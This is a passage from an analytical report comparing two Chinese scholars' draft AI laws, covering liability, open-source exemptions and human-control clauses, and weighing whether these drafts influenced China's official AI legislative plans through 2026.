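| Company releases it | Filing within 10 working days, if off the list (Art. 44) | Registration within 7 working days of a notice that it is critical AI (Art. 53) |
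| Hospital adopts it | General principles only, if the hospital counts as a user | Medical licences, and AI output serves only as a reference (Art. 72) |
| A patient suffers harm | Company pays if it breached its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault (Art. 66) | Hospital pays if at fault, and company pays if it breached its duties (Art. 86) |

Under the Scholars' Draft, this model could qualify as critical because of its size or because its answers affect patients' lives. If it did, and the company were sued as its provider, the company would have to prove it was not at fault.

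Under the Model Law, if only the hospital's doctors use the model, the hospital is probably a user with few specific duties. Article 66 does not cover a user's mistakes, so whether the hospital pays would presumably depend on ordinary medical liability law. If it puts the model into an app for patients, it probably becomes a provider and has to file, manage risks and carry out audits itself. It would also need its own permit if medical advice were on the list. Under the Scholars' Draft, such an app would probably make the hospital a provider too, and perhaps a provider of critical AI.

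Patients have stronger rights under the Scholars' Draft than under the Model Law. Article 35 of the Scholars' Draft gives anyone whose interests AI may significantly affect the right to an explanation and to have people take part in a new decision. The Model Law gives the right to an explanation to the user of the AI, which in this example is the hospital or its doctor.

If a hospital builds its own diagnostic system on a company's model, Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft makes the hospital liable for violations. The company shares liability only if it knew, or should have known, about the illegal activity and did nothing.

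A free, open-source release changes the outcome most. Version 1.0 of the Model Law would apply as before, and version 2.0 might reduce the company's liability. Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law. Han Xuzhi, a co-drafter, defended this in the symposium, arguing that open-source providers can't control what others do with their models. Han described an exemption for providing such models, so the hospital would still be subject to the law. But the article is broader and, read literally, would also free the hospital from the rule that AI output is only a reference.

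### Severe risks from advanced models

Both drafts have clauses that a regulator could use against severe risks, but neither sets a level of dangerous capability at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. They also don't require tests for specific dangers, such as a model helping to build weapons or evading human control.

The Model Law is stronger on human control. Article 4 requires that people can always supervise and control AI, and Article 50 requires providers of listed systems to ensure people can intervene or take over at any time. Foundation model developers must manage risks to national security and the public, and create an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders (Article 43).

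Article 34 is the draft's closest equivalent to an emergency shutdown. If a security incident leads a developer to find a problem from the development stage, the developer must suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is solved. That could work for a model on the company's own servers, but it would do little about copies that other people had already downloaded.

Jason Zhou took the draft's clauses on human control and foundation models as evidence that Chinese experts share some international concerns about frontier AI. In the same forum, the writer Johanna Costigan praised the draft for dealing with present problems instead of doomsday predictions. The draft supports both readings, because it contains those clauses but most of its duties concern ordinary product safety.

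The Scholars' Draft deals with advanced models most directly in Article 77, which would require developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment" and other technical means to make it safe, assess it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results. The draft doesn't define value alignment, but it presumably means training a model to act in line with human values. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. Today's large language models would probably qualify, since the definition doesn't require a system to match people at most work.

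Article 77 does not specify what a developer must do if an assessment goes badly. Under Article 56, companies must respond to incidents involving critical AI and may interrupt the system when necessary, so the decision to switch it off is largely theirs. Article 82 lets regulators suspend a business after a serious violation. None of these provisions would bind the developer of a free, open-source model, however capable the model is.

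## How the meetings and drafts relate to official legislation

China has not published an official AI bill, so nobody can yet compare the scholars' drafts clause by clause with an official text. The State Council had put an AI law in its plans two months before the first Model Law came out, so the drafters did not put the subject on the agenda. They could still have influenced work on the law through their posts in the society, their contact with officials, advisory reports or journals.

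### The society's link to the drafts

Zhou Hui is the only person known to be both a senior officer of the society and a leader of the Model Law team. There may be others, because no full list of the society's officers is on record.

Writing as a CASS researcher in the Beihang University symposium of May 2024, Zhou said the Model Law had reached version 2.0 after repeated discussion with people from many sectors. Zhou did not mention the society or name any meetings. Some of that discussion could have taken place at the society's annual meeting, but this is a guess.

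No available record shows that the society commissioned, endorsed or formally discussed either draft. Endorsement seems unlikely, since drafters would have good reason to advertise it and neither Zhou nor Zhang Linghan does so in the symposium. Discussion is much more plausible, since speakers could easily have debated the drafts in a panel that has no public record.

Other leaders of the society have published their own views. *人工智能立法* (Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, 2024) cites two articles from 2024. In one, Shen Weixing, a vice president, proposes a general law combined with specific rules for particular uses. The other, by Zhou Hanhua, the secretary-general, discusses how China should position its AI legislation. The officers seem to write as individual scholars, without a shared text.

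### Officials, reports and journals

Staff of the legislature heard Zhou Hui and other scholars discuss an AI law at Peking University in June 2024, but that was not a society event. The officials listed for the society's July 2026 conference came from the courts, a city justice bureau and a government research institute, and none is known to be drafting an AI law.

Sometimes the authorities consult these scholars directly. In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court held two meetings on a draft opinion about AI that assists judges, Legal Daily reported. Zhang Jun, the court's president, chaired them, and Shen Weixing and Zhang Linghan were among the scholars who attended. Participants suggested leaving room for future uses, bringing in more AI specialists and asking more frontline judges for their views. The meetings are good evidence that a central body listens to people in this circle.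 But the opinion deals with the courts' own use of AI, so they provide little evidence about who would influence a law for companies.

In its 2026 plan, the Standing Committee promises closer contact with the China Law Society, think tanks and research institutes, and more use of their research. The promise appears in a passage on legislative theory and does not mention AI. No report on AI from the society to the legislature is public, but advisory reports often circulate internally, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

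The journal debate is the best documented route, at least on the scholars' side. The Beihang symposium had eight contributors, including people from both drafting teams. Its editors wrote that support for faster AI legislation had become the mainstream view among scholars, but that they still disagreed about the legislation's aims, structure and rules. One contributor, Yang Jianjun, quoted a 2023 book on legal AI by Jiang Wei, who is probably the society's president.

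There is no evidence that officials used the symposium. Cheng Ying's job may matter more than the article Cheng wrote for it. Cheng is an engineer at a government research institute, close enough to officials for them to learn Cheng's views without reading a journal.

### The official plans from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee's five-year plan, published that September, did not mention an AI law. The State Council listed the draft again in May 2024, as Xu and Zhang recount. That July, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify a statute.

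The wording of the legislative plans changed in 2025. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 included AI legislation. Chambers, another legal guide, describes a shift from the standalone law in earlier plans to AI's "healthy development". The State Council's 2025 plan probably made the same change, but its exact wording was not confirmed for this report.

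Meanwhile, lawmakers added a short clause on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law, which was evidently much easier to agree on than a new AI law. Article 20 of the amended law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for companies. The Standing Committee first reviewed the amendment in September 2025, according to Singh, and passed it before the end of the year.

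In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, said the legislature would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that same month that the justice minister, He Rong, expected to introduce rules on airspace management that year but promised only faster legislative research on AI.

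The authorities published both yearly plans on 11 May, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) confirms. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) notes that the plan also covers separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI. "Comprehensive legislation" could mean one broad AI law, but the plan no longer lists a draft under that name.

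The Standing Committee was more cautious. Its plan lists 34 bills for review in 2026, and none is an AI law. Another section, on preparatory projects, names 22 laws to write or revise, including a telecommunications law, and then adds several broad subjects, among them the healthy development of AI. The relevant bodies are to speed up their research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review "depending on circumstances".

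The timetable could still be faster, because the same plan allows the Standing Committee to add bills when Party decisions require them, including decisions on new technology and industry. But an unnamed preparatory project is at a much earlier stage than a bill awaiting its first reading.

Officials kept repeating the commitment. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, told a press conference in May that the government would speed up study of comprehensive AI legislation, Huanqiu reported. In September another vice minister, Li Mingzheng, said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects that year. *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (齐, 2026), a short report, names only five of them, none of which is an AI bill.

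The Justice Ministry's statement of November 2026 had limited significance. Yang Xiangbin, who heads the ministry's bureau for public legal services, made it at a Beijing seminar on international commercial law. He said China should strengthen "top-level design" and advance AI legislation, according to the Beijing News, whose report mentions no bill or timetable.

Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was more specific on 3 November, promising faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, together with safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law. No official draft had appeared by early December.

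### The dispute over a comprehensive law

Few of the scholars on record oppose a general AI law altogether. They disagree mostly about when to pass one and how much it should regulate.

Supporters argue that companies need to know what the rules are. Yu Fei, a vice president of CUPL and a council member of the China Law Society, told a Beijing seminar in autumn 2026 that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability increase the cost of compliance. The Beijing News reported that Yu wanted a systematic law to set basic principles, duties and liability, so that companies would bear responsibility in proportion to what they do and can control.

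At the symposium, Zhou Hui added that China's existing AI rules rank too low in the legal system, which limits what they cover and the tools they can give regulators. For example, the government's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property, but China's Copyright Law has no clause on training models. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed for the Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), said courts can use the 2023 rules to judge what care a company should take, but cannot rely on them directly to decide whether training infringes copyright.

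Closing this gap does not require a comprehensive AI law. Zeng proposed amending the Copyright Law and publishing judicial interpretations and guiding cases. The case for a single statute is stronger where rules overlap, because amending each one separately could leave conflicts between them.

Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University is more cautious. Xu and Zhang report that he favours making rules for particular fields and uses first, to meet practical needs, and considering a unified law later. They contrast him with Zhang Linghan, who wants a unified framework.

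Scholars at CASS disagree too. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same law institute as Zhou Hui, told Legal Daily's Chen Lei (陈磊) in July 2026 that China should legislate field by field and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that China's small, quick rules have worked well, and that AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Zhi added that court cases and local experiments would give national lawmakers more experience to draw on.

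Zhi's conditions for a comprehensive law are that lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules work. AI may never stop changing long enough to meet the first condition, so Zhi's approach could postpone the law indefinitely. But Zhi accepts part of the supporters' case and would eventually move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking law.

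Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed with Zhi, took a position between the two camps. Dai thought regulators could reuse many of the tools they had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. Dai wanted a new law to concentrate on a framework setting out the values everyone in the industry must consider, who decides what, and by which procedure. In 2024 Dai had doubted that an AI statute could contain much real regulation, a difficulty this proposal largely avoids.

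Both sides cite rapid technical change. In the 2024 symposium, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang argued that the risks of generative AI had become fairly stable and easy to classify, even after systems such as Sora and Claude appeared, and that the next task was therefore to build a unified system of regulation. That judgement now looks premature. In September 2026 Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, described AI agents as systems that act in the real world and need rules on identity, authorisation, records and control. Yet Li also called for faster work on an "AI Basic Law", according to China Science Daily.

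The cost to industry is another concern. Xu and Zhang argue that China is still catching up with the United States and lacks a domestic market large enough to support rules as strict as Europe's. They also worry that a law might classify a technology such as self-driving cars as high-risk early on and keep restricting it after it becomes much safer.

Cheng Ying takes the same view of China's position but supports a law, provided it concentrates on high-risk systems and gives small companies lighter duties. Cheng reported that many small AI companies were poorly prepared for existing rules, so identical duties could favour large firms. The disagreement over cost is therefore mainly about the law's contents. A short framework law could cost companies less than the present overlapping rules, while a permit scheme might cost them more.

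The most likely compromise is a general statute with separate rules for particular uses. Shen Weixing's proposal takes this form, and Xu and Zhang adopt it. The Procuratorial Daily describes an early consensus among scholars that China cannot write a comprehensive law in one step. Even some of the drafters agree, including Zheng Zhifeng of the Scholars' Draft team.

### Two tests of influence

Zheng's symposium article is a good first test because it closely resembles the State Council's 2026 plan. In 2024 Zheng described a general AI law supplemented by laws on algorithms, computing power, data and particular applications. The plan also combines comprehensive legislation with rules on those three elements and the main uses of AI.

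The match is striking, but an official could reach the same structure without reading Zheng. Engineers and policymakers everywhere describe modern AI in terms of algorithms, computing power and data, and Zheng took that description partly from an American think tank. Anyone planning a broad AI law in China would also have to fit it around existing rules for particular uses of AI.

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes. Shen Weixing explained in a CCTV interview that the opinion lets open-source providers avoid liability because they offer their work free of charge and cannot control what others later do with it. Han Xuzhi had used much the same reasoning in 2024 to defend the open-source exemption in the Scholars' Draft.

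Shen knew what had been controversial during the drafting of the court's opinion, so a scholar connected with the society may have had some part in the drafting. But the EU's AI Act also has exemptions for free and open-source systems, and Chinese scholars and judges could both have borrowed the idea from it. The court's rule is also narrower, since it concerns liability in disputes, whereas the Scholars' Draft would exclude free, open-source AI from the entire law.

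Shen also said in the interview that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, the line Zhang Linghan had used in 2024. Zhang had borrowed it from a report on Premier Li Qiang, so Shen could also have picked it up from official sources. The repetition therefore doesn't prove that an idea passed from the Scholars' Draft to people around the court.

Hangzhou's draft AI regulation of August 2026 resembles the Model Law in more detail. According to a report on Hangzhou's news site, the city's planners gave open source its own chapter, with provisions on foundations, licences and compliance certification. They also proposed liability protection for open-source data. Version 2.0 of the Model Law also encourages open-source foundations and includes compliance guidelines and reduced liability. Several matching details are better evidence of influence than one shared principle, but the report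 doesn't cite any expert draft as a source, and Hangzhou has its own reasons to attract open-source developers.

Similar rules can also come from ordinary legal reasoning. In November 2026 the National Data Administration proposed that an AI company's reasonable precautions could help reduce or remove its liability, Yicai reported. Both scholars' drafts reward good compliance in some form. Any system that makes liability depend on fault does the same, because a company that took proper care is less likely to be at fault.

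The Model Law's two most recognisable proposals, a negative list and a National AI Office, are more distinctive and would make a better test of influence. The accounts of these official texts mention neither. If an official bill included either one in similar detail, the case for influence would be much stronger, especially if the drafting papers named the scholars whom officials had consulted.
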